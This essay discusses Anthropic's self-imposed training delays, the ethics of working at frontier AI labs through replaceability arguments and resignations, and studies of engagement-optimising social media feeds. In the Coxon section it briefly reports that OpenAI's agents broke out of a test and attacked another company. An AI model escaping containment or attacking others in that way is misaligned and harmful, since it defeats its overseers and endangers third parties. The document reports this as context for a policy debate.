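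Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators access, which made the company easier to check but did not slow it down. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls this an excellent commitment but says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, which made the same one, has given evaluators all the access its wording implies. He thinks the companies mean well but have trade secrets to protect.

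On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how quickly AI systems could build their successors and let regulators block models whose capabilities had outpaced their safeguards. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes the limit on building successors as a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

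This time Anthropic also slowed some of its own work. It said it had delayed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to develop more capable ones. It also said it had moved more than 100 people from capabilities teams to alignment and security and had fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities.

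Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it. The effect on the overall pace looks much smaller. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had been growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, growth over the year would still be about 1.7 times the earlier rate (46/52 × 1.9). Progress wouldn't stop, because Anthropic can keep improving the models it already has.

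The 14-day wait might matter more over time. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so two weeks is a large part of the time between models. Staff who used the most capable of them estimated, mostly in informal polls, that it made them about 12 times as productive. During the wait, however, staff can still use the previous model, and they can use the new one for safety work. As Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety.

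The post also notes that outsiders never saw the original training schedule, and that the prospectus had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in October. The delay was therefore older news than the headlines implied, but also more believable, since a false statement to investors carries legal risks. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy the shares at the end of that day, so the rise does not prove that the essay was good marketing.

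### Influence over the race, or a contribution to it

Amodei calls his theory of influence a "Race to the Top". He says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom came because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. This is plausible because AI companies compete hard for staff, but the evidence for it is his own recollection. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some recruits name a practice to fit in at Anthropic.

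The response to the September essay is better evidence, because other people can observe it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported its call, and later that month the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. By contrast, developers carried on after an open letter asked them to pause in 2023. On this reading, rivals listened to Amodei because, unlike a university professor saying the same thing, he ran a leading company, knew from the inside how fast AI was speeding up, and had something to lose.

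It is hard to know how much of the response was due to Anthropic. By September developers had seen AI speed up their own research, and the attack had involved OpenAI's agents, so OpenAI had reasons of its own to agree. Companies also give up little by supporting a slowdown until somebody enforces it. Anthropic has had even less influence on law. President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with the call, and the Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves.

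The less favourable reading is that Anthropic helped create the race it now wants to slow. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes serious harm more likely. But he observes that Anthropic is winning the race and had been telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. He does not think the industry should regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

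Amodei concedes part of this. He writes that a leading company can pull others upwards more strongly, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the Race to the Top works to some extent even for a company that is not ahead. Mowshowitz stresses this point because it suggests Anthropic could have kept much of its influence from second place while adding less to the pressure on everyone else. He also thinks the safety practices Anthropic wants others to copy are still badly inadequate, so he does not consider them worth a faster race to superintelligence.

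Anthropic did not start the race that followed ChatGPT, and if it had never existed, many of its engineers would probably have built models for OpenAI or Google. It therefore bears less of the blame for the early race. This excuse is weaker for a company at the front, because its rivals have to respond to each new model it releases. The same reasoning also reduces the credit Anthropic can take for its benefits, since some of its staff would have done safety research elsewhere.

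Amodei opposes a federal bill that would stop states from going further, and he says that complying with new rules should not protect AI companies from being sued for the harm they cause. Both views expose Anthropic to costs, so a company that wanted regulation only to protect its position would probably ask for a different law. Mowshowitz supports both views, but warns that a company can write an impressive risk report for regulators without changing what it does.

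Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree most about stopping. Amodei regards a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He believes AI can be built safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei believes this, or of how the company would find out it was wrong. The second question is especially pressing because Anthropic warned in 2023 that a situation where building AI safely is impossible could look like one where it is easy. Amodei has said he will extend the training delay if progress on safety is unsatisfactory in January, but Anthropic will judge that progress itself.

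## Researchers who chose capability employers

Anthropic's founders reasoned that if powerful AI is coming anyway, a careful company should be among those building it. Many people who join such a company reason the same way about themselves. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973).

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to work, which strains the family and harms their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons and says he cannot accept. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the work will continue without George, and that the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples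 and will probably do the research with more zeal.

Utilitarians judge an action by its effects on everyone's welfare, so they would say George should take the job. His family will be better off, and the research will go more slowly than it would under his rival. Williams doubts that the answer can be so obvious, but he doesn't think side effects can change what a utilitarian should say. George may feel guilty, for example, but if taking the job is right, a utilitarian must consider the guilt irrational and can't consistently give it much weight. Refusing might set an example, but George has no public position, and other chemists have probably made up their minds.

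Williams mainly argues against negative responsibility, the idea that people are as responsible for what they knowingly fail to prevent as for what they do. His second case is Jim, a traveller in South America who can save nineteen prisoners by shooting one himself. If he refuses, a man called Pedro will kill all twenty. Williams accepts that the prisoners' relatives could then truthfully tell Jim he could have prevented the killings. But Jim doesn't make Pedro shoot, because his refusal only leaves Pedro free to carry out his own plans.

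The same is true of George's rival. One of Williams's examples of a commitment that matters deeply to people is the abolition of chemical and biological warfare. A utilitarian would have George set that commitment aside because of what another man intends to do. George would also have to treat his revulsion as an unpleasant feeling to weigh against his salary, when to him it expresses the thought that the work is wrong. Williams writes that someone who comes to see his moral feelings that way has lost his integrity "in the most literal way".

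This gives George a reason to refuse even if refusing does nothing to slow the research. It gives less guidance to someone whose deepest commitment is to prevent an AI catastrophe. George wants no part in chemical weapons, but a safety researcher may join Anthropic because they believe it is the best way to keep their commitment. Whether they are right depends on the company and the job.

### The excuse that someone else will do it

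Jonathan Glover examined the older chemist's argument in a 1975 essay, later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). One of his examples is a scientist who wishes his country did no research into chemical weapons but takes a job doing it because someone else would otherwise. Glover notes that a hired killer could say the same, since somebody will always take the work. But the argument is hard to refute if you judge actions by their consequences.

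Glover separates the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway from a weaker one, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagines a hundred armed bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, each with a hundred beans on their plate. Each bandit takes one villager's plate. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every plate. No bandit has noticeably harmed anyone, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of it. If a hundred acts together cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it.

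AI progress is a matter of degree in this sense. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 engineers together raise the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. That is an expected loss of 80 million of the eight billion people alive, or 8,000 for each engineer, so an engineer's share isn't small just because thousands of others contribute.

But if another engineer would have done the same work, refusing saves none of the 8,000. People often reply by asking what would happen if everybody acted that way. Glover thinks this does not help, citing an argument by the philosopher David Lyons. A full description of the scientist's act has to mention that someone equally qualified would take the job if he refused. With that included, asking about everybody gives the same answer as asking about one scientist.

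Glover is more hopeful about the side effects of refusing the job. A scientist who cares about doing good will probably make better use of his time elsewhere than the other applicants would. His refusal may also make the research slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and it lets him campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job and worked as slowly as he dared, he would have to lie constantly, and the habit might spread to the rest of his life.

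Even counting side effects, an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects may do more good by taking the job, and George is close to being that scientist. But Glover thinks people underrate one kind of side effect, which he calls a spiral. When people abandon a currency, confidence in it falls, and more people abandon it. Resignations from a company could spread in the same way.

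According to the lecture notes in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), Glover's essay also considers the worry that people would use such arguments to rationalise terrible behaviour, and the possible remedy of keeping the arguments secret. Secrecy can no longer work in AI, because nearly everyone who fears the technology and still works on it already knows the argument.

### A calculation with a replacement

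The effect of taking a job depends on who would have taken it otherwise. It can be written as

V = (s − h) − a + p(h′ − s′)

where s is the safety benefit of one's work at the company, h is the harm from the capabilities it adds, and a is the good one would have done elsewhere. The replacement would bring a benefit s′ and a harm h′. The last quantity, p, is the chance that refusing the job brings in someone who would not otherwise have done this kind of work. It is high when many qualified people are waiting for a place. When qualified people are scarce, the company has to leave the job empty or hire from a rival, which then has a gap of its own, so p is low.

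Suppose a researcher would do 10 units of harm and 6 of good at the company, or 2 units of good elsewhere. Before counting the replacement's effect, the net value of taking the job rather than working elsewhere is 6 − 10 − 2 = −6. The table includes that effect, with p = 0.9 for a large pool of candidates and p = 0.3 for a small one. All the numbers are invented.

| Replacement | Large pool | Small pool |
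|---|---|---|
| Equally able, does no safety work (h′ = 10, s′ = 0) | +3 | −3 |
| More zealous, does no safety work (h′ = 15, s′ = 0) | +7.5 | −1.5 |
| Less able, does no safety work (h′ = 5, s′ = 0) | −1.5 | −4.5 |
| Equally able and equally careful (h′ = 10, s′ = 6) | −2.4 | −4.8 |

If George declines the job, a more zealous person will take it, which is the situation most favorable to accepting. This situation is unusual, because employers normally offer a job to the person they expect to do it best, so the next candidate is likely to be less productive and therefore less harmful. And if the next candidate is just as worried about AI, taking the job adds hardly any safety. This may well be common at Anthropic, since Amodei says many recruits come because of its responsible practices.

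If the replacement would be equally able but do no safety work, the result is positive only if p is above 0.6. AI companies compete hard for experienced researchers, which suggests that p is low for those researchers. Beginners are probably easier to replace.

A researcher who does no safety work starts at −12. Even with a large pool, an equally able replacement raises this only to −3. Being easy to replace can cancel most of the harm of taking a job, but the job is worth taking only if the replacement would do more harm, as George's rival would.

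### Joe Carlsmith's decision

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, where he studied the risk of AI systems seeking power. In 2025 he left for Anthropic and publicly explained why. His new job was to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. This is quite different from ordinary capabilities work, but it supports a company that does a great deal of it.

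Carlsmith thought there was a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's entire future, and a serious chance that Anthropic itself would cause this or play an important part in it. He believed that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. The most promising plan he knew of amounted to getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem. He wrote that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any of these companies continue.

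He still thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, though he was less sure than he wanted to be. A frontier company can study the newest models, share evidence of danger and support the right regulation, and he thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do so. He felt worse when he imagined the AI industry without Anthropic. But he admitted that this comparison depends on what its staff would otherwise be doing, and he was wary of counting on the company to do good things that would cripple its business.

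The company's overall effect didn't decide for him whether to work there anyway. He knew people who worked on safety at institutions he considered much more likely to be harmful, and he thought they were right to be there. A new employee should expect by default to strengthen whatever the institution is already doing, but a particular job can have the opposite effect. In the formula above, s can be larger than h for one person even if the company as a whole does more harm than good.

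Carlsmith acknowledged that work with these good consequences could still be morally impermissible. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with his organs, and someone could likewise think it wrong to help build a technology that might kill everyone. He had no full theory of when such work is permissible, but relied on a fairly strong intuition that people such as Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, were right to work there.

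He also considers choosing as if one were setting a policy for everyone who reasons in a similar way. One researcher who joins a company barely affects the race, but a thousand who join for the same reason might affect it a lot. For companies, this seems to favor stopping, because every developer might be better off if all of them held back. Carlsmith replied that some developers intend to go ahead whatever anyone else does. They don't share Anthropic's reasoning, so Anthropic would not be choosing for them if it stopped. Similarly, in Grace's game, a player whose rival is certain to build loses less by building too. The reply is weaker for individual researchers, since many of them do share Carlsmith's reasoning. If they all refused, companies would lose many people who are hard to replace, but also most of the staff who care about safety.

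Carlsmith answered several practical objections:

- **Endorsement.** People might take his move as approval of everything Anthropic does. He accepted that it showed some approval, since he would be less comfortable at some of its competitors, and he published his disagreements so that nobody would read too much into it.
- **Talent.** Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who work on safety, which could encourage groupthink and make them reluctant to criticise it. He mostly conceded this, but thought his particular job was worth more there than elsewhere.
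- **Speech.** He needed approval to publish about his work at Anthropic, but could write about anything else if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He expected informal pressure too, and said he would treat it as a strong reason to leave if he could no longer write as he wished.
- **Money.** Shares in the company would give him a reason to favour its success over safety. He meant to keep his finances in a state where he could afford to leave or to see the shares lose value.

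One commenter objected to the last answer, saying that a person who evaluates Claude's character should not stand to lose a fortune by finding it unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real but planned to accept the shares for now. He wanted to be able to give money away, and he also cared about his own security and helping his family. An Anthropic employee said that owning shares hardly affected their decisions. Another commenter replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them.

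Critics also thought Carlsmith's reasons supported refusing the job. One commenter said his statements about the danger gave a very different impression from the rest of what he wrote. If the benefits of superintelligence don't currently justify the risk, as Carlsmith believes, the only good reason for a company to build it is that others will do so anyway, which is the argument the older chemist made to George. Carlsmith had also written that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race, and that he wished he were more confident it would. A commenter asked what conditions would make that the right choice. Without an answer, it is hard to know what would count as a reason for him to leave.

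Carlsmith's position is consistent, just as a fisherman can want a law against overfishing and still fish until there is one. But the fisherman keeps taking more fish and comes to depend on the income. Carlsmith's job gives him a better defence, because most of the harm he might do at Anthropic comes from the trust and prestige he lends it, and from any commercial value in a better-behaved Claude. Someone who makes the models more powerful can't use that defence, even if they share all his views about the company.

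### The anonymous experts' advice

The experts who replied to 80,000 Hours gave advice ranging from near-total refusal to encouragement. Expert 5, the strictest, compares AI companies to people pulling an asteroid towards Earth in the hope of a profit. Expert 5 says that people who need a job in AI should find a company that neither advances the frontier nor publishes its research, and that they should not work if they can't avoid contributing to humanity's destruction.

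Expert 3, who expects capabilities work to hasten the end of everything, makes an exception for research that a team keeps strictly private. The team must also be able to recognise when its own system is unsafe, which Expert 3 thinks is rarer than being willing to try. Expert 3 also answers the claim that real alignment research has to wait for better AI. Suppose a problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, but humanity has only five years after AGI arrives. Researchers would solve half the problem in those five years and would need ten years before AGI to solve the other half, so bringing AGI forward uses up time they need.

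Other experts think the answer depends on the job. Expert 1 thinks a junior engineer at an AI company probably gains enough skill to outweigh the harm, even if capabilities work is quite harmful overall. They consider raising money for a company or publicising its results worse, because this advances capabilities a lot and teaches little that helps with safety. Expert 4 would support someone taking a very senior job if they will press the company to take existential risk seriously. Expert 6 would turn down work on the main obstacles to AGI, however good it is for one's career, unless it has a clear benefit for alignment or careful safeguards. The same expert tells students not to worry about their projects.

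Expert 8 points out that money already draws far more people into capabilities than 80,000 Hours could send. In the calculation, this suggests a large pool and a high p. It also means that whoever takes the job instead may not care about safety.

Experts 1 and 4 warn that a workplace changes people's beliefs. Expert 4 can easily imagine someone who joins OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, makes friends there and comes to think the danger is exaggerated, perhaps without hearing any argument that would have convinced them before they joined. Expert 4 recommends keeping friends who worry about AI, while Expert 1 would like safety researchers to spend part of their careers outside the companies. If a change in beliefs led the researcher in the table to do 2 units of good instead of 6, the +3 in the first row would become −1.

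### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. A friend once tried to persuade him to leave pretraining because it might be dangerous for the world, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Coxon stayed; he worried about superintelligence but assumed that governments would agree to slow AI down if necessary.

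In 2026 Coxon moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that he switched from pretraining to safety research a week before he resigned, but he still had a "feeling of impending doom". On 8 September he announced on X that he had left. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards an AI that could improve itself.

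Coxon's two main reasons in TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* were that AI development was speeding up and that it was not under control. He had seen how fast models were improving at mathematics, and OpenAI's agents had recently broken out of a test and attacked another company. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he hadn't seen Anthropic sacrifice safety, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also thought that fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped people justify pressing on. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of its shares, though he still had shares in OpenAI.

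In his announcement, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives in Turkish, Coxon directly answered the founding argument of companies like Anthropic. He argued that anyone who joins the race should be extraordinarily confident that no better course is available, and he thought there was one. In his view, the attack by OpenAI's agents had made an agreement among American companies more feasible, although a global agreement might require sacrifices such as a temporary ban on improving models.

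Many of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him about the danger. He told TIME that a kind of fatalism kept them at the company, because they believed that the race would happen anyway and that the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes his question to them: "Should you put your head down because ‘it’s happening anyway’"? Glover examined this excuse, and Coxon responded to it by using the moment to call for different conditions.

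Williams thought George was too obscure for his refusal to influence anybody. Coxon was also obscure, but his post had more than 115 million views within about a day. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that senior staff tend to be more worried than junior ones. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for the industry to slow down.

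It's hard to tell how much of this Coxon caused. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter about slowing down, and the attack by OpenAI's agents had alarmed the industry before he left. Another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, had quit in late August to join METR. If resignations do start the kind of spiral Glover described, Coxon's may have strengthened it, but his wasn't the first.

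Coxon's case also gives some support to the argument for joining an AI company in order to be heard, since an outsider who said the same things would probably have attracted much less attention. But he first did three years of capabilities research, which he told TIME he definitely regrets. Anyone who copied him would advance capabilities for years without knowing whether people would listen afterward, and the next resignation may surprise the public less.

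Those who stayed faced criticism too. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, was angry that Hubinger and Marks could describe such a danger and continue working for the company. He wants developers to stop building one kind of system, agents that run unsupervised for days with hacking tools and few safety checks. He thinks the companies would lose almost nothing by stopping. Hubinger would probably answer that this would not be enough, because he fears superintelligence. Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent by themselves, but thinks they can do enormous harm without being superintelligent. He considers the question of what engineers should refuse to build urgent either way.

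### Mechanize and the question of whose knowledge it was

Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett were researchers at Epoch AI, which measures and forecasts AI progress, before they founded Mechanize in 2025 to help automate all work. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces and tasks that AI developers can use to train models to do people's jobs. The founders did not treat this capabilities work as a regrettable compromise.

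Much of Epoch's money had come from Open Philanthropy, and people worried about AI relied on Epoch's research. Critics accused Mechanize's founders of using knowledge and reputations that safety funding had helped to build to accelerate AI. Some also felt betrayed by people they had considered allies. Others answered that the founders had never been part of the safety movement in that sense. Barnett, for example, had publicly argued against high estimates of the risk before Mechanize existed.

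If the founders never shared the fear, they did not abandon a commitment, and George's problem does not arise for them. But that does not answer the complaint about funding. Forecasts of AI progress are useful to both regulators and investors, and forecasters learn what limits current models, which helps anyone who wants to remove those limits. A funder may get biased forecasts if it hires only worried people, but if it hires sceptics, it has to accept that they may later act on their scepticism by working on capabilities.

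Mechanize's founders defend their view of the risk in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The founders object that this theory makes hardly any predictions that people could check before the disaster. They say believers count a model's bad behavior as confirmation but respond to good behavior by saying that a more powerful model would behave badly. The founders prefer to rely on evidence from existing models, which mostly seem to understand what people want and do it.

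It is fair to ask this of anyone who is certain of doom, but a claim about systems that do not exist yet can be true even if it is hard to test. An engineer may have good reason to think a bridge that has carried cars without trouble will collapse under a heavy lorry. The optimistic view also depends on good behaviour continuing in systems more capable than any researchers have tested. Many people who fear AI do not claim certainty. Carlsmith's double-digit probability and Hubinger's 10% are compatible with current models behaving well most of the time.

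Replaceability matters less to Mechanize's founders than to George or Carlsmith. The founders expect automation to bring great wealth and better medicine, so they consider most of the harm in the formula a benefit. If they learned that nobody else would have done the work, they would see that as another reason to do it.

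## Social media feeds that optimise for engagement

Mechanize's founders prefer to judge AI by the behaviour of systems that already exist. Social media feeds are a good first example, because billions of people use them and researchers have run experiments on tens of thousands of them. Most feeds rank posts largely by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. Engagement is a proxy objective, so a feed that maximises it can be misaligned with its users' interests.

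In the 2022 post on low-intelligence systems, DialecticEel argues that such a feed can do serious harm without being clever, and compares companies' A/B tests to clinical trials. Most trials use simple statistics, yet DialecticEel considers trials the best tools available for checking and improving medical treatment. An equally simple comparison might do a lot of harm when it measures clicks instead of health.

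### A test between two headlines

Suppose a news site has two headlines for the same story. Readers click on the first 4% of the time and the second 5%, but the site doesn't know this yet. It shows each headline to 10,000 people and gets about 400 clicks for the first and 500 for the second. With samples this large, the weaker headline would win by luck only about once in 3,000 tests. The site then gives the second headline the remaining 980,000 views, which produce about 49,000 clicks. The first would have drawn about 39,200, so the test gained the site about 9,800 clicks.

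The program only compares the click totals for two headlines. It has no data on the readers or the story, so it works equally well whether the winning headline is clearer or more alarming. The extra clicks probably did readers some good if the headline won because it was clearer, but if it won by exaggerating, 49,000 people opened the story with a false idea of what it said. The site's writers can also see which headlines win and will write more like them, so the next test may compare two exaggerated headlines.

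DialecticEel imagines an extreme version, in which anyone who reads a certain piece of content immediately sells everything they own, gives the money to a company called MegaCorp and spends the rest of their life raising more for it. MegaCorp's recommendation algorithm would only have to show this content to everybody. Such content may not exist, but people who post on a platform have a strong incentive to make content as close to it as they can.

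DialecticEel's formula, average influence multiplied by exposure time, approximates the sum of a company's influence on a person at every moment:

ΔH = ∫ (∂H/∂C) dt

Social media users are exposed to their feeds for a long time. A hypothetical person who uses a feed for two hours a day spends 730 hours on it in a year. A one-hour documentary would need 730 times the feed's hourly influence to have the same effect. The formula describes one person, so a platform's total effect is the sum over all its users.

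The approximation has no unit for the change in a person, so it can't distinguish harm from benefit. It also ignores direction. A feed that pushes someone's opinion one way for 100 hours and back again for the next 100 has no net effect, but multiplying the average size of the push by 200 hours gives a large number. The approximation also assumes that the thousandth hour changes a person as much as the first.

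### Where the intelligence is

Dagon, who objected that finding gripping content takes a complex search, also rejected the comparison with medicine. Dagon argued that trials are a small part of developing a treatment, and that a great deal of work by people and complicated computer systems goes into a drug before anyone tests it. DialecticEel agreed that making a drug is much harder than deciding which one to give, but replied that the decision determines what happens to patients. If one piece of content worked on everybody, a simple procedure called a multi-armed bandit would be enough to find it, by trying several options and gradually showing the more successful ones more often.

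Dagon is right that most of the intelligence comes from people, but a simple program can still direct what those people do. If the news site judged headlines by asking readers the next day whether each one had described its story fairly, the same writers would soon write different headlines, even though the program would be no more intelligent.

The definition of the system should therefore cover everything the objective steers, including the program, the writers and the company that chose to count clicks. That larger system is not low-intelligence, so the title of DialecticEel's post is true only of the program. This is still enough to support the point about AI, because a crude program can make capable people work towards the wrong objective without any of them being more intelligent than people already are.

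A cleverer program could do more harm, though. Another commenter asked readers to imagine a recommender that could work out what each person might do next and offer a slightly corrupted version of it, alternating fear with just enough calm to keep them coming back. DialecticEel had similarly conceded in the post that a highly intelligent recommender with a record of someone's past could build up stronger effects over time. Real feeds are somewhere between these imagined recommenders and the headline test. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement for each tweet, including whether the user would reply or linger on it for two minutes. Those predictions require machine learning, but the algorithm is still a narrow system.

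### What users say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what Twitter's algorithm chose with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected, for each one, the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

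The chronological tweets show what people would have seen from the accounts they chose to follow. This comparison matters because researchers once suspected that YouTube's recommendations led people to extreme channels, but later studies found that many viewers got there through subscriptions or links from other sites.

The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings usually vary.

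| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side afterwards | +0.08 |
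| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 means that the average tweet chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than about 68% of the chronological ones. With a difference of 0.17, about 43% of ratings would still fall on the other side of the average.

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. The algorithm picked political tweets to hold users' attention, but users said they wanted these tweets less than the political tweets in a chronological list. For tweets in general, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices. Judged by what users say they want, Twitter's feed was therefore misaligned mainly in its choice of political tweets.

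These results don't yet show that anyone was harmed. Someone can dislike a tweet without being harmed by it, or enjoy one that misleads them. Milli and colleagues measured feelings immediately after each tweet, and they say the changes in opinion may not last. Their participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

Ranking by stated preference has problems too. The researchers picked the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of roughly 20. These were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People may sincerely want a feed that makes them less fair to their opponents, just as they may approve of a chatbot that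 flatters them. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, they greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side.

### Switching the algorithm off and on

Researchers can learn more about lasting effects from experiments that change someone's feed for weeks. In the largest, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for three months and reported the results in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

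People given the new feeds spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook they saw almost half as much uncivil content, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, as Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge or in affective polarization (hostility towards the opposing party and its supporters).

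Related experiments had similar results. Removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds left people knowing less about the news but did not detectably change their political attitudes. Another experiment cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including polarization.

Meta could not block the findings, but it had a large part in choosing the questions and methods. An independent observer whom Iyer quotes thought this had affected the researchers' independence, though he also called the studies rigorous. Meta also made emergency changes to its ordinary feed during the same months, so the comparison group was not using the usual version.

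These null results are evidence against a large and easily reversible effect on polarization. But the experiments tested what happens when someone who has used an algorithm for years stops using it, and the effect of stopping may not be the reverse of the effect of starting.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as switching it off. They ran the experiment on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023, without the company's help. They paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, and the rest had been using the algorithmic one.

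Switching on X's algorithmic feed made people use X more and moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a favourable view of Ukraine's president. Switching the feed off had no comparable effect in the other direction. Neither change had a significant effect on affective polarization, party identification or wellbeing.

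The accounts people followed help to explain this. X's algorithm showed posts from news organisations 58% less often than the chronological feed did and posts from political activists 27% more often. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off keeps the accounts it introduced, so it still affects what they see.

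This is a good reason not to read the Meta results as proof that algorithms have no political effects. The explanation is incomplete, because people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways that surveys miss. Gauthier and colleagues also warn that the direction of the effect is specific to X at that time and may depend on what its owner wants. A change in someone's political opinions isn't a harm in itself, and people will judge this one according to their own politics. Still, the result shows that a feed can change people's views without their asking for it, and that turning the feed off may not undo the change.

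### Changing what the algorithm favours

Another alternative, besides a chronological feed, is to keep a platform's algorithm but move certain posts up or down. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this with X's feed in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which was published in Science in 2025. They used a language model to check political posts for eight things, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties, and moved posts that contained at least four.

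The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. Their feeds were unchanged for the first three days. One group then saw 91% fewer of the hostile posts than its comparison group and afterwards felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. A group that saw 23% more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates had wide margins of error, with the first ranging from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed, but not in the survey after the experiment.

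This is better evidence than a correlation would be that some posts make people more hostile, but it is weaker evidence on whether optimising for engagement promotes those posts. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. An engagement-based algorithm might therefore spread hostility mainly by spreading political posts in general. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) tests optimising for engagement more directly. In a controlled experiment, a ranking that rewarded engagement and personalised its results made audiences more polarised and led people to more extreme content. The researchers built that ranking themselves, so the experiment shows a possible mechanism but doesn't measure the size of its effect on a real platform.

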